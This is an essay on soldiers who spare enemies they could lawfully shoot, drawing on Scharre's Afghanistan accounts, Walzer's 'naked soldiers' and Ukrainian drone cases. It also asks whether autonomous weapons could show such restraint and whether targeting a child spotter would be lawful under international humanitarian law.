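# Lawful but withheld fire: soldiers who spare legal targets, and whether machines could

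## What does it mean to hold fire when the law allows a shot?

Early in the war in Afghanistan, a girl of five or six with a couple of goats walked a long loop around a US Army Ranger sniper team on a mountaintop. The soldiers later realised that she had been reporting on them by radio. They did not shoot her, and none of them suggested it. Paul Scharre, one of the Rangers and later an analyst of military technology, told the story in *Army of None*, a 2018 talk about his book of the same name. He says the laws of war would have allowed them to shoot her.

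Soldiers sometimes choose not to shoot a person in their sights, even though the law and their orders would let them kill that person. The practice is much older than computers, but it now comes up in disputes about weapons that select their own targets, because a machine built to apply the law might be unable to make that choice.

### Law, rules, orders and choice

The outermost layer is international humanitarian law (the laws of war), the treaties and customs that limit whom and what a force may attack in armed conflict, and how. Its principle of distinction requires attackers to aim only at fighters and military objectives, never at civilians. Civilians lose that protection while they take a direct part in hostilities, so the legality of shooting the girl depends on whether her scouting counted as direct participation. Proportionality forbids an attack, even on a lawful target, if the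 attacker expects the harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The duty of precaution requires whoever plans or decides on an attack to do what is feasible to check the target, choose weapons and methods that limit harm to civilians, and call the attack off if the facts turn out to be different. The law also protects anyone *hors de combat* (French for "out of the fight"), which covers people who have surrendered, prisoners, and those disabled by wounds or sickness, provided that they do not fight on or try to escape.

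A person or object that passes all these tests is a lawful target at that moment, but may not be one a minute later. For this reason, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes and monitors respect for these treaties, insists in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that the rules presuppose human judgement of the particular situation, and that nobody can hand the legal determination to a machine process.

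On the usual reading of the law, an enemy soldier is a lawful target because he is an enemy soldier, even if he is not threatening anyone. The other side may shoot him while he is eating, sleeping or walking away, unless he is *hors de combat*. The law of targeting consists mostly of limits, but within them it permits a wide range of killing, including many deaths that make little difference to the war.

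Armies narrow what the law permits through rules of engagement, their own orders on when troops may fire. These rules may be stricter than the law but never looser. A government that wants to keep local people's support might forbid its troops to fire at anyone who has not first shown hostile intent, or require a general's approval for air strikes near houses, even where the law would let a lieutenant order them.

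The next layer is the orders that the commander on the spot gives for the day's task, such as to watch a road until dark, let single vehicles pass, or keep quiet until the others are in position. These orders usually narrow the permission further, but a commander can also direct soldiers to take shots that the law and the rules allow but don't require. The last layer is the soldier's own choice whether to fire.

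An invented case shows how a soldier can hold fire at the last layer when the other three allow the shot. A corporal with a rifle is watching a stretch of road at dawn when an enemy signaller in uniform, carbine on his back, comes along to mend a field cable. He belongs to the enemy's armed forces, is unhurt and shows no sign of giving up, so neither distinction nor the protection of people *hors de combat* rules out the shot. There are no civilians within a kilometre, so there is no expected civilian harm to weigh under proportionality. The corporal has taken precautions by checking the uniform and badge through a good scope, and a single rifle bullet is about as discriminating as any weapon. The rules of engagement permit fire at any identified enemy soldier, and her orders for the morning leave single soldiers to her discretion. When the signaller takes off his helmet, she sees that he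 is perhaps eighteen and singing to himself, and she lowers the rifle.

The corporal's choice is an example of withheld fire, a decision not to take a shot that both the law and the rules of engagement allow. Because she acted out of concern for the man in her scope, it is also discretionary mercy, the narrower kind that most of the argument is about. By noon the cable is working again, and someone in her own platoon may suffer because she didn't shoot.

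The "decision" to hold fire need not be a conscious one. Scharre recounts that the Rangers later discussed what they would do the next time a civilian came upon them. They considered catching the person and searching for a radio, but nobody suggested shooting. A soldier who cannot think of shooting as an option still holds fire, and it would be odd to say that only soldiers who struggle not to shoot show restraint.

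### Restraint of other kinds

Change one fact in the corporal's morning and the same lowered rifle is a different act.

Suppose the signaller has raised his hands, and a lieutenant orders the soldier to shoot him anyway. If she refuses, she is obeying the law, which protects a man who surrenders. She had no lawful shot to give up. Refusing can take more courage than sparing a lawful target, but it is evidence that soldiers will keep to the law under pressure, not that they will spare people the law lets them shoot. A machine that applied the law exactly would also refuse.

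Or suppose the rules of engagement forbid fire at anyone who has not shown hostile intent. The corporal may want to shoot, but she holds fire because she follows the rule, so whoever drafted it deserves the credit for the signaller's life. Engineers could build this sort of restraint into a machine by giving it the same rule, at least if the machine could recognise hostile intent.

Tactical restraint is harder to classify. Suppose a soldier could shoot an enemy signaller, but an enemy convoy is due within the hour and a shot now would give away the ambush. The shot is lawful and her rules permit it, so if she declines it, she is withholding fire by the bare definition. But she spares him to preserve surprise, not out of mercy, and would have shot him if the convoy had been cancelled. A soldier who holds fire for fear of drawing return fire also meets the definition without acting from mercy.

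Doubt about identity is the remaining source of confusion, and probably the most common. A figure on a misty road with something long on his back may be a farmer with a hoe. Additional Protocol I of 1977, the main treaty on the conduct of hostilities, requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, so an army bound by it may not shoot until the mist lifts. A cautious soldier may go further than the law asks and hold fire over a doubt that most lawyers would dismiss. She then withholds a permitted shot, but she does so for fear of a mistake. Better sensors would reduce this kind of restraint in people and machines alike, and few would regret that. They would make no difference in the case of the singing signaller, because the corporal could see him clearly.

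A soldier can feel sorry for a man, be unsure of him and worry about return fire all at once. From a distance, holding fire looks the same whatever the motive, so the evidence for mercy rests heavily on what soldiers later say about their reasons.

### Weapons that select their own targets

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. According to the ICRC, its sensors measure properties such as heat, shape, movement or radar emissions. The weapon applies force when the readings match a stored "target profile", such as the outline and speed of a type of military vehicle. The person who activated it does not know in advance who or what it will hit, or exactly when and where.

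Scharre describes two anti-radar weapons that differ in whether a person picks the specific target. A pilot who has detected an enemy radar can choose to attack it with a missile that homes in on its signal. The operator of an Israeli Harpy drone need only suspect that there are radars somewhere in the area, because the drone can circle for up to two and a half hours, search over hundreds of kilometres and find them itself.

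An autonomous weapon does not need artificial intelligence. The ICRC's definition includes landmines, though they are crude examples. It excludes weapons that only steer themselves or lock on to a target a person has already chosen, as well as software that only advises a human decision-maker. Noah Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, complains that no one can agree on what the term means, and *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) points out that an expansive definition covers anti-radiation missiles and many self-guided munitions as well as the Terminators of science fiction. Human supervision further complicates the definition. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry, counts a sentry gun as autonomous even if a commander can switch it off at any time, because once it is on it both selects and engages whatever moves in its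 area, faster than anyone could follow.

Autonomous weapons today are mostly used in ways that don't raise the question of mercy. According to the ICRC, armed forces typically use them against incoming missiles and other projectiles, radars and warships. They use most of them where there are no civilians or where barriers keep civilians out, and an operator who can step in supervises nearly all of them in real time. The standard examples are the rapid-firing guns that defend ships against missiles and the systems that protect vehicles against incoming rounds. Mercy is not at issue when the target is a missile, though it could be with warships and radar posts, which have crews. The ICRC also sees militaries loosening the limits on where they use autonomous weapons and against what, and two reports from 2026 support this.

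One case is a test near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, about two years earlier. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) relays a *New Scientist* report that a Ukrainian team sent ten quadcopters towards the front line with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and that two Russian soldiers died. The Oxford Internet Institute's (2026) summary of *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* attributes the account to a senior figure in the Ukrainian defence industry, which is a reason for some caution. If the account is right, the instructions made no exception for a soldier who was wounded or surrendering, let alone for one whom a person might have spared.

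The other report has more physical evidence behind it. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone flew at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Andrew E. Kramer's *New York Times* story of August 2026, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reports that Ukrainian officers and forensic investigators concluded that human operators had programmed the drone to fly to that station, and that near the end it selected its own target, most likely propane tanks. Investigators found no antennas through which a pilot could have steered it, but they did find an unencrypted commercial Nvidia minicomputer whose code listed the kinds of object the drone was to recognise. All of this comes from the Ukrainian side, though Nvidia confirmed the make of the computer from photographs of two other drones.

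On this account, the drone in Zaporizhzhia was looking for tanks of gas, and the people were near them. The case is therefore weaker evidence about machines that single out human beings than the headline suggests, but it is strong evidence that armies now let drones make the final selection in a city. Earlier drones on both sides used machine vision only for the last stretch, after a pilot had picked the target, which does not make a weapon autonomous by the ICRC's definition. Meduza (2026) adds that Ukraine is running its own trials of self-targeting systems in Crimea, with no reports of deaths from them as of August.

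Apart from the ban on anti-personnel landmines, no treaty specifically forbids autonomous weapons aimed at people. In August 2026 the UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC warned that the world was "dangerously close" to letting machines target humans (Al-Monitor, 2026). In November a UN weapons conference ended without launching treaty negotiations. According to Magnus Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), it settled for a promise to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

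### Two questions about a machine that gets the law right

The usual objection to these weapons is that they will get the law wrong. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC finds it difficult to picture realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could be aimed at people without a significant risk of unlawful attacks on civilians or on fighters who are wounded, sick or surrendering. That may well be correct for any machine now in prospect. But even if engineers built a weapon that sorted lawful targets from unlawful ones as well as the best military lawyer could, every time, the signaller on the road would still be a lawful target.

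The rules on attack in the laws of war forbid certain attacks and permit the rest, so a machine that never fired would comply with them. Scharre thinks a machine programmed to comply with the laws of war would have killed the girl with the goats, but that depends on a further decision rule, which somebody has to supply, for whether to fire once the machine finds a target lawful. Would exact application of the law by itself remove the restraint that soldiers sometimes show, or would the decision rule remove it?

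The other question is when the decision to spare someone is made. The ICRC argues that because users of an autonomous weapon cannot know which strikes it will make, they must judge beforehand whether every strike it could make would be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as it is active. Mercy would have to be decided beforehand too. The corporal did not know she was going to spare anyone until the helmet came off, and with an autonomous weapon there may be nobody watching at that moment. Unless a person can still intervene in that particular attack, which is one meaning of "meaningful human control", someone has to foresee the boy and his singing, or something enough like them, and write it into the decision rule months ahead. It is not obvious that anyone can or should do that.

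## Which cases have been reported, and how good is the evidence for them?

### The girl with the goats

The Rangers had climbed by night to a position near the Pakistani border to watch for Taliban fighters coming across. At sunrise they were much easier to see than they had hoped, because there were few trees and little other cover. Scharre says in the 2018 talk that people in the nearby village knew they were there before the girl set out. She walked her long circle openly, looking at the soldiers while they looked at her, and left. Not long afterwards some Taliban fighters arrived and the Rangers, in his words, "took care of them". The gunfight brought the whole village out, and eventually the team had to leave.

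Letting her go may therefore have put the team in more danger, though it is hard to say how much. Scharre doesn't claim that her report brought the fighters. The villagers had already noticed the team, so someone else might have sent for the fighters anyway. He mentions no American casualties.

The accounts differ most on when the team found out about the girl's radio. In the talk, Scharre says "Later we realized" and then that they heard it chirping, which could mean a few minutes later or after she had gone. In Stanford News' *In Drell Lecture, speaker calls for ethics and humanity*, a report of a lecture he gave at Stanford, the team "soon" realises that the goats are a ruse and that the child is passing its position to the Taliban. In Freethink's *Should war robots have "license to kill?"*, a magazine article that combines an interview with material from his book, the radio chirps while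 she is still circling.

If the Rangers knew about the radio while the girl was in range, they spared someone they knew was spotting for the enemy. If they worked it out after she had left, then when they held their fire they knew her only as a small child who had come to look at them, and few soldiers would need special restraint not to shoot her.

The team later talked about catching and searching the next civilian who came upon them. If they found a radio, they would know that the enemy might already have their position. If they found none, they might have a couple of hours before the person could get back to the village and tell someone. This plan suggests, though only weakly, that they had been unsure about the girl's radio during the encounter. But by the time they talked, they knew what she had been doing and had been through the gunfight, and shooting such a person still "never came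 up". The conversation is therefore better evidence of restraint than the encounter, though it is easier to be merciful in conversation than on an exposed mountaintop.

In Scharre's talk, the girl leaves, fighters arrive, and the team withdraws after the fight. Stanford News and Freethink both leave out the fight and the withdrawal, so their readers don't learn that armed men arrived soon after the soldiers let the girl go. Freethink also includes two details that are not in the talk: a farmer spots the team first, which comes from the book, and Scharre has the girl in his rifle sights. The rifle detail makes it look as if he was deciding whether to shoot, but his point in the talk is that nobody had a decision to make.

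All these versions come from Scharre himself. In a conversation published in 2021 on the website of CNAS, the Washington think tank where Scharre works, the journalist Wesley Morgan says that Scharre went to Afghanistan as a Ranger private alongside some of the most secretive American units. This supports Scharre's record of service but is not evidence for his story about the girl. His accounts do agree on the core of the story (her age, the goats, the radio, no shot).

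Scharre tells another story from Afghanistan in an interview with 80,000 Hours and in *Robots That Kill*, a Council on Foreign Relations podcast episode. A man was coming towards his patrol along a ridge, and Scharre moved to a spot where he could watch him unseen. He could hear the man talking but didn't know whether it was to other fighters, into a radio or to his goats. Scharre settled behind his sniper rifle, ready to shoot if the man turned out to be an enemy. When the man began to sing, Scharre thought it very unlikely that a fighter would sing a report over the radio. He decided the man was a goatherd, watched him a little longer and left.

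Scharre had come to believe that the man was a civilian, whom he had no right to shoot, so this was not a case of sparing a lawful target. He tells 80,000 Hours that somebody, presumably the girl, had earlier approached his team under cover of herding goats while reporting by radio. When he faced a grown man who might be doing the same, he did ask himself whether to shoot. The girl's age seems to have kept anyone from considering shooting her, but two stories from one soldier can't establish that.

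### Walzer's naked soldiers

The political philosopher Michael Walzer (1977), in *Just and Unjust Wars*, found the same story again and again in war memoirs and letters from the front. A soldier on patrol or sniper duty has an unsuspecting enemy in his sights and must decide whether to shoot. Walzer quotes five examples under the heading "Naked Soldiers". As far as he can tell, none of the five narrators was a soldier who never fires his weapon, and all could give some reason for hesitating.

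The fullest account is by Emilio Lussu, an Italian lieutenant who fought the Austrians in the First World War and later became a socialist leader and anti-fascist exile. He and a corporal had moved by night to a place overlooking trenches that the Italians had repeatedly attacked without success. In the morning he watched the Austrians drinking coffee and was amazed, as if he had not expected to find people there. A young officer came into view, and Lussu took aim. The officer then lit a cigarette, and Lussu wanted one too.

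Lussu was well hidden and had time to think. He believed that the war was necessary, that he had obligations to his men, and that it was his duty to fire. But picking out a single man who had no idea of the danger seemed to him different from leading a hundred men against another hundred, and he decided it would be murder. He told the corporal that he wouldn't fire on a man alone like that and asked whether the corporal would, but the corporal refused too.

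Raleigh Trevelyan, a British soldier at Anzio in Italy in the Second World War, had to decide quickly whether to spare a German. He and his men were enjoying the first signs of spring after a pink sunrise when one of them pointed out a man in German uniform, wandering like a sleepwalker across their line of fire, and asked whether to "bump him off". Trevelyan told him just to scare the man away. Everyone laughed except a sergeant, who said they should have killed the German because his friends would now learn exactly where the British trenches were.

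Lussu and Trevelyan are the clearest cases of discretionary mercy in the set. Each man was sure who his target was, was not afraid of him, and knew of a military reason to shoot.

George Orwell's case is less clear. He was sniping from a forward position on the republican side in the Spanish Civil War when a man, presumably carrying a message, jumped out of the opposite trench and ran along the parapet, half-dressed and holding up his trousers. Orwell had come to Spain to shoot at "Fascists", but the man struck him as a fellow creature, and he held his fire. He also admits that he was a poor shot, unlikely to hit a running man at a hundred yards, and that the trousers were only part of the reason. Walzer points out that Orwell writes only that you don't feel like shooting such a man, which is weaker than saying that you should not.

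In May 1917, the poet Wilfred Owen wrote to his brother about an incident that happened while his unit was marching along a sunken road. The men thought they had passed some German outposts and rushed to line the bank with bayonets fixed. They saw one German running towards them with his head down and his arms stretched out in front, as if he meant to dive into the earth. Nobody offered to shoot him because he looked too funny, and the British soon took him prisoner. Walzer allows that the men may have been waiting for an order. He doesn't raise the possibility that the German, who was running towards the enemy alone, may have been trying to surrender, in which case the law might already have protected him.

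Robert Graves, another poet of the same war, withheld his own fire but did not spare his target. Through a telescopic sight he saw a German about seven hundred yards away taking a bath. He disliked the idea of shooting a naked man, so he handed the rifle to the sergeant beside him, saying that the sergeant was the better shot. Graves did not stay to watch. The sergeant hit the German. Walzer hesitates to call Graves's reluctance a moral feeling and wonders whether it was an officer's disdain for an ungentlemanly act.

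*War Classics* (Spenceley, 2026), a reassessment of Walzer's book for a military history magazine, describes the five as soldiers whom snipers spared. But Graves's target was killed, and Owen's unit was on the march. Leaving out the killing makes mercy look simpler than it was, as do shorter versions of Scharre's story that omit the gunfight.

### What Walzer takes from them

The law lets soldiers shoot an enemy even while he is bathing, so the men who refused to fire gave up a permitted shot. Their refusals broke no rule and did not create one against such shots. Walzer writes that a soldier in an enemy's sights appears to regain his right to life when he is not fighting, but does not. The appearance interests Walzer because it shows something about how soldiers lose that right.

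Walzer argues that everyone starts with a right not to be attacked. People lose it by becoming dangerous to others, and a soldier becomes dangerous by joining, or accepting conscription into, a class of people whom the state trains, arms and orders to fight. War is the business of that class even when one of its members is taking a bath, so enemy soldiers may still shoot him because he belongs to it. But a soldier looking through his sight sees one man, who threatens nobody at that moment and is doing something the soldier might do himself. For Walzer, saying that someone has a right to life means recognising him as a fellow creature in this way, whose person is as valuable as one's own. He therefore thinks the refusals to shoot are central to what he calls the war convention, the norms about how to fight.

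He calls the soldiers' decisions not to fire acts of kindness, more passionate than principled, and does not treat them as a duty. He notes that most of the soldiers thought killing the man would have been justified. He likens their restraint to supererogatory acts, which do more good than duty requires, except that these soldiers do less than they are permitted.

This recognition depends on a guess about what the other man is thinking. Walzer concedes that the case might be different if the bather were thinking only of the coming battle and how many enemies he would kill. He finds that unlikely in an ordinary soldier, who mostly hides, is frightened and prays for a minor wound that will send him home. Walzer is probably right about most soldiers, but nobody could confirm it about a particular one from seven hundred yards away.

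People have tried to turn this feeling into a rule. In the nineteenth century an English writer on war said that killing a lone sentry at long range could only be called "murder". Francis Lieber's code of conduct for the Union Army in the American Civil War forbade troops to fire on outposts, sentinels and pickets except to drive them in. Walzer imagines extending this until armies could attack only soldiers who were actually fighting, in set battles with a clear beginning and end. He says that wars of roughly that kind have taken place, but that the arrangements have never been stable because they favour the larger and better-equipped army, and the weaker side refuses to give up the ambush and surprise it needs.

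Scharre's girl fits Walzer's reading badly. The soldiers who were bathing, smoking or on the heath had stopped fighting for a moment, or looked as if they had. The girl was helping the Taliban the whole time she was in view (whether that made her a lawful target is a separate question). In the talk, Scharre gives other reasons why shooting her would have been wrong: she didn't know any better, someone had pressed her into it, and she didn't want to be part of the war. These reasons concern responsibility, so they would apply to a child with a radio however hard she was working. They would hardly apply to the Austrian officer, a grown man who might have shot Lussu if he had seen him first. So soldiers may spare people on at least two different grounds, and a soldier can be moved by one without being moved by the other.

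In *Programmed to Obey*, the law professors Yuval Shany and Yahli Shereshevsky (2025) draw a third lesson from the naked soldiers, distinct from fellow feeling and innocence. They point out that Walzer never claims that soldiers' emotions reduce suffering overall. They think the cases show that soldiers can step outside their roles in war, whether out of compassion, on moral grounds, or on an impulse that nobody foresaw or can explain. This reading needs less evidence than Walzer's, because it requires only that Owen's companions and Orwell could have fired and didn't, whether or not the companions pitied the running German or Orwell's motives were pure. But it also makes the cases less admirable, since soldiers who held back on an impulse nobody can explain might just as inexplicably have fired.

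### Surrenders under drones

In the war in Ukraine, pilots watch through cameras as their drones close in on individual soldiers, and several reports describe a pilot sparing a Russian soldier. In May 2023, near the end of the battle for Bakhmut, operators from the 92nd Mechanised Brigade had an armed drone over a man in a trench when he threw his gun aside and raised his hands. The drone unit's commander confirmed to CNN's McCluskey, Dean and Voitovych that the operators held back.

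Two years later, an infantryman also put his hands up as a pilot from another brigade flew a drone at him. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian troops capture Russian soldier using FPV drone* (2025) reports that the pilot used the drone to escort him to Ukrainian lines, where infantry from a neighbouring unit took charge of him. Asher McShane's *Ukrainian drone drops water for dying Russian soldier* describes a video in which a grenade from a drone fails to kill an injured man. When the drone returns, he is lying on his back, pleading with his hands. The crew drops him water and leads him to safety.

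None of these cases is comparable to Lussu's or Trevelyan's, because a man who has surrendered, or whose wounds have put him out of the fight, is no longer a lawful target, even though Ukrainska Pravda writes that the pilot "chose" not to kill. The drone cases show that a crew can obey the law in the last seconds of an attack, but not whether it would have spared a man who was still a lawful target.

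Press reports are also likely to overrepresent surrenders. In all three cases, Ukrainian forces supplied the video or a statement. An army has good reasons to publicise a surrender, because it may encourage other enemy soldiers to surrender and shows its own troops obeying the law. It has no such reason to publicise a pilot who let a healthy, armed enemy walk away, and the pilot has good reasons to keep quiet about it.

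Asami Terajima interviewed six former drone pilots for *You try not to look at the face* (*Kyiv Independent*, 2026). Dmytro Havinskyi, who hunted Russian soldiers with small commercial drones until 2023, made it a rule never to look at a man's face before killing him, because the face could stay with him for the rest of his life. Serhii estimates that he killed about 130 people. He sometimes thinks of his home village of 300 or 400 people, which could not replace 130 in ten years. Mariia, who despises the Russians for invading, calls killing them "a joy" and says the excitement is a way of protecting her mind.

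Spenceley compares Walzer's five cases with the drone operators of Ukraine and asks how an operator feels during a target's last moment of terror. Terajima's interviews suggest that operators differ a good deal. Havinskyi's rule is the most relevant answer here. He adopted it to protect himself, but it would also have kept Lussu from looking at an Austrian officer long enough to want a cigarette. A drone's camera may show its pilot more of a man than Orwell could see at a hundred yards, but the pilot can still decide not to look.

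### How far to trust the stories

In the typical case, the shooter is hidden and the target doesn't know he is in anyone's sights, so only the shooter can say what happened, and no amount of research can fix that. A surrender can be confirmed by the prisoner, his captors and, nowadays, video. The best-documented cases of soldiers who did not shoot are therefore likely to be surrenders, which don't count here because someone who has surrendered is not a legal target.

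Lussu's corporal, Trevelyan's men and Scharre's team could supply some of the missing evidence, but our accounts of what they said and did come from Lussu, Trevelyan and Scharre themselves.

The accounts vary in reliability. Owen wrote to his brother during the war, and Trevelyan's book takes the form of a diary. Graves published his autobiography in 1929, more than ten years after the armistice, and Lussu's memoir came out nearly a decade after that. Over years of retelling, a person can turn a few confused seconds into an orderly story with a clear motive. Most of these men were also professional writers, who would have known that a detail such as a lit cigarette makes a scene more vivid. This is no reason to think they made the stories up. Several of them included details that weaken the moral, which an inventor would probably have left out. Orwell mentions his bad aim, Graves mentions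 the sergeant who fired, and Trevelyan mentions the sergeant who thought him a fool.

Motives are harder to check than events. Orwell is unusually honest in saying that his stated reason only "partly" explains why he didn't fire. Other narrators may also have been cautious, tired or doubtful of hitting anything, and left that out when they wrote. A soldier may not even know why he didn't fire. Scharre's account avoids some of this difficulty because he reports that a subject did not come up, which a team-mate could confirm or deny, and describes no inner struggle.

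Five stories that a philosopher picked to illustrate an argument can't show how often soldiers spare enemies they could lawfully shoot. Orwell says it happens all the time in wars. Walzer replies that he doesn't know what evidence Orwell has, or whether Orwell means that soldiers often don't feel like shooting or that they often don't shoot. It is also unclear whether the memoirs make such restraint look more or less common than it is, because soldiers who spared an enemy against their comrades' wishes have a motive to hide it, and most soldiers never write a memoir.

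The reported cases probably understate the harm that mercy can do, because stories in which it went badly are likely to be missing. Owen's German became a prisoner, but the men whom Lussu, Orwell and Trevelyan spared went back to the war. The Austrian officer whom Lussu spared may have led a raid the next night, and if he killed somebody in Lussu's company, Lussu would have had no way to connect the death to him. A soldier who did make such a connection might not want to publish it, and a soldier killed by the man he had spared could not. Trevelyan's sergeant raised the danger at the time, but Walzer does not record whether he was right.

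## Would shooting the child spotter have been lawful, and was anyone obliged to do it?

The girl was a civilian, although Scharre calls her a combatant. He argues that the shot would have been lawful because the laws of war set no minimum age for combatants and she became one by what she did. Combatants are members of the armed forces of a party to a war between states. The enemy may attack them at any time, and no court may punish them merely for fighting if they follow the laws of war. Nothing suggests that a child of five or six with a couple of goats belonged to any armed force. A civilian who joins the fighting remains a civilian. She loses her protection from attack only, in the treaties' words, "for such time as" she takes a direct part in hostilities, and she regains it when she stops.

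This makes Scharre's claim harder to prove, because the soldiers would have needed good grounds for thinking that she was taking a direct part in hostilities at the moment they fired.

No treaty defines direct participation in hostilities. The usual starting point is the ICRC's *Direct Participation in Hostilities*, non-binding interpretive guidance published in 2009 after several years of consulting outside experts. *Totality of the Circumstances* (Krebsbach, 2017) contrasts it with the US Department of Defense's Law of War Manual, which relies on the circumstances of each case rather than a fixed test. The two approaches lead to much the same conclusion about a spotter, since the manual's examples of direct participation include acting as a lookout and relaying information for an ambush.

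### The girl and the three tests

The ICRC counts an act as direct participation in hostilities only if it threatens enough harm, would cause that harm directly, and has the right kind of link to the conflict.

The harm can be to a party's military operations or capacity, or it can be death, injury or destruction inflicted on legally protected people or things. Military harm need not be grave, or even happen, if somebody could reasonably have expected it at the time. Passing on tactical information for an attack is one of the ICRC's examples, and a footnote describes a case close to the girl's, in which a civilian woman kept peeking into a building where troops had taken cover, to show the attackers where they were. The experts thought the test was how important her information was to the attack. The girl easily meets that test, because the exact position of a few men on a bare mountaintop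 is very useful to anyone who means to attack them. The villagers had already noticed the team, so she may have had little to add, but she had walked right round it and could say how many men there were and where they lay.

Direct causation is less certain. The act must either cause the harm in one causal step or be an integral part of a specific, coordinated operation that causes it. A child's radio report doesn't harm anyone in one step, so the answer depends on whether she was part of such an operation. The ICRC treats people who mark targets or pass tactical intelligence to attacking troops as direct participants. One of several lookouts at an ambush is also a direct participant, even if the ambush would have worked without him. People who make weapons, lend money or cook for the fighters are not, however badly the fighters need them. Gathering intelligence counts if it serves a specific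 attack, but not if it only adds to one side's general knowledge.

If fighters were already preparing to attack the team and had sent the girl to locate it, she was in the same legal position as the lookout. But if somebody in the village just wanted to know who was on the mountain, and decided what to do after hearing from her, a careful lawyer could argue that she had only gathered information that others later used. The fighters' arrival soon afterwards would fit either account. This uncertainty is the weakest point in the case that she was participating directly, and nobody on the mountaintop could have resolved it.

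The link to the conflict, or "belligerent nexus", requires that the act be designed to help one side by hurting the other. The ICRC judges this by the purpose of the act, whatever the person doing it wants. It accepts that civilians forced to take part, and children too young to be recruited lawfully, can therefore lose their protection. Scharre says in the girl's favour that she was pressed into it and didn't want to be part of the war, but neither point matters under this test.

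He also says she didn't know any better, which might count in her favour. The ICRC makes an exception for people who are totally unaware of the part they are playing, such as a driver who doesn't know he is carrying a remote-controlled bomb. A child who knows she is telling the men where the soldiers are is not totally unaware, even if she has no idea what the men will do. A child whose uncle had hidden a switched-on radio in her bag and told her to take the goats out would be much closer to the driver. In Scharre's telling, the girl looked at the soldiers the whole way round, which suggests she knew what she had come for.

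So she probably met all three tests if there were fighters at the other end of the radio. She would have lost her protection only briefly. The ICRC counts the journey to and from a hostile act as part of it, until the person has put the equipment away and moved on to something else. On that view, the Rangers could lawfully have shot her as she carried the radio home, but not the next morning, when she was only minding goats. Some military lawyers dislike this "revolving door", which lets a person farm by day and fight by night. The ICRC replies that what a civilian did yesterday doesn't reliably predict what she will do tomorrow. It reserves permanent loss of protection for members of armed groups whose continuous job is to fight.

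### What the team knew

Additional Protocol I requires soldiers to presume that a doubtful target is a civilian. The United States has never ratified it, but in 2023 the Pentagon revised its manual to tell commanders to treat people as protected unless the information at hand indicates otherwise. According to the ICRC, soldiers need less certainty than a criminal trial requires, and how sure they must be depends on the intelligence they have, the urgency of the situation, and the harm a mistake would do to them or to civilians.

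Whether the shot would have been lawful depends on when the team understood what the radio meant, and the accounts disagree about that. If they understood only after she had gone, a Ranger who fired earlier could not have justified the shot by the fact that she really was spotting for the Taliban, because the law judges an attacker on the information reasonably available to him when he fires. In that version, the team did only what the law required by holding fire.

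If the radio chirped while she was still circling, the team had a little evidence. They could tell from a chirp that there was a radio, but not who was at the other end or what the child was saying. Their exposure made the decision urgent, but nobody was shooting yet, and a mistake would have killed a child. They could have kept listening, as Scharre did with the goatherd on the ridge, although every minute would have given her more time to report.

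Scharre's confidence that the shot was legal therefore seems to rest on what he knew by the end of the day.

### Whether her age matters

Even if the team had been left in no doubt because an interpreter beside them could hear the girl reading out their position, she would still have been only five or six.

In the official American view, a child's age makes no difference. The 2015 edition of the US manual states that direct participation "does not depend on that person's age", a line the legal scholar René Provost quotes in an essay that the Royal Society of Canada republished. Matthew Happold, who wrote a book on child soldiers in international law, puts it more brutally. *Targeting of Children in Non-International Armed Conflicts*, by Fikire Tinsae Birhane, quotes him as saying that children who take part in the fighting "may be shot, shelled, bombed or bayoneted" like any other combatant.

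A gap in the treaties gives this view some support. Provost points out that they ban the recruitment of children and protect those who are captured, but do not address children while they are fighting. Children can also be dangerous. The first American soldier killed by enemy fire in Afghanistan was reportedly a Special Forces sergeant shot by a 14-year-old boy. In Sierra Leone in 2000, British soldiers hesitated to fire on the West Side Boys, an armed group made up mostly of children, who took them prisoner. The hesitation did not ultimately spare the children, because the assault that ended the crisis two weeks later killed between 25 and 150 of the group.

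Provost agrees that a child can be a lawful target. But he thinks that the sight of a child should itself raise a doubt, and that soldiers need clearer facts to overcome it than they would for an adult. They would presume that each of the ICRC's three tests was unmet until the evidence was clear. The same presumption would help a child regain protection. An adult fighter in uniform who runs away may only be falling back to fight again, but soldiers should more readily accept that a running child has given up. Birhane adopts the argument and adds that children are less able than adults to manage how their conduct looks or foresee its consequences.

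This would have protected the girl while the team had only a chirp to go on, but not from men who could hear and understand every word.

Some lawyers oppose special treatment for children because they argue that it rewards armed groups for sending children forward. Birhane answers that the groups recruit children anyway and that soldiers hesitate anyway, so the law would only be catching up with practice. The evidence for this hesitation includes a round-table discussion at which two retired US Army officers said that their soldiers avoided using the same methods against children as against adults, even at extra risk to themselves. A retired general thought that if he had ordered soldiers to kill a child, they would have tried "very, very hard" to find another way. But nearly everyone in the discussion called this a moral obligation, not a legal one. That weakens Birhane's case more than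 Birhane allows, because a practice becomes customary law only when states follow it in the belief that the law requires it.

Frédéric Mégret's *Targeting Child Soldiers* proposes that armies treat child soldiers somewhat like military medics or chaplains, and attack them only while they are taking part in hostilities. This would change the child's status but not the evidence needed for an attack. Mégret imagines a commander who bombs a training camp and kills hundreds of child soldiers who are in no position to fight that day. Under the ordinary rule the bombing is lawful because the children are members of the enemy's forces, a result he finds obscene. Sri Lanka's air force was accused of such an attack in 2006. He admits that he knows of no state practice supporting his proposal. It would protect a uniformed boy asleep in a barracks, but it would not change the girl's position. As a civilian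 she already had the protection Mégret wants for the boy, and if she lost it, she did so by taking part in hostilities.

The International Criminal Court has moved the line in the other direction, probably without meaning to. In March 2012 it convicted Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader, of recruiting children under 15 and using them to "participate actively in hostilities". Many of the children had worked as guards, escorts or servants, and the judges wanted the crime to cover as many of them as possible. So they held that "active" participation is wider than "direct" participation and includes support work that exposes a child to real danger as a potential target.

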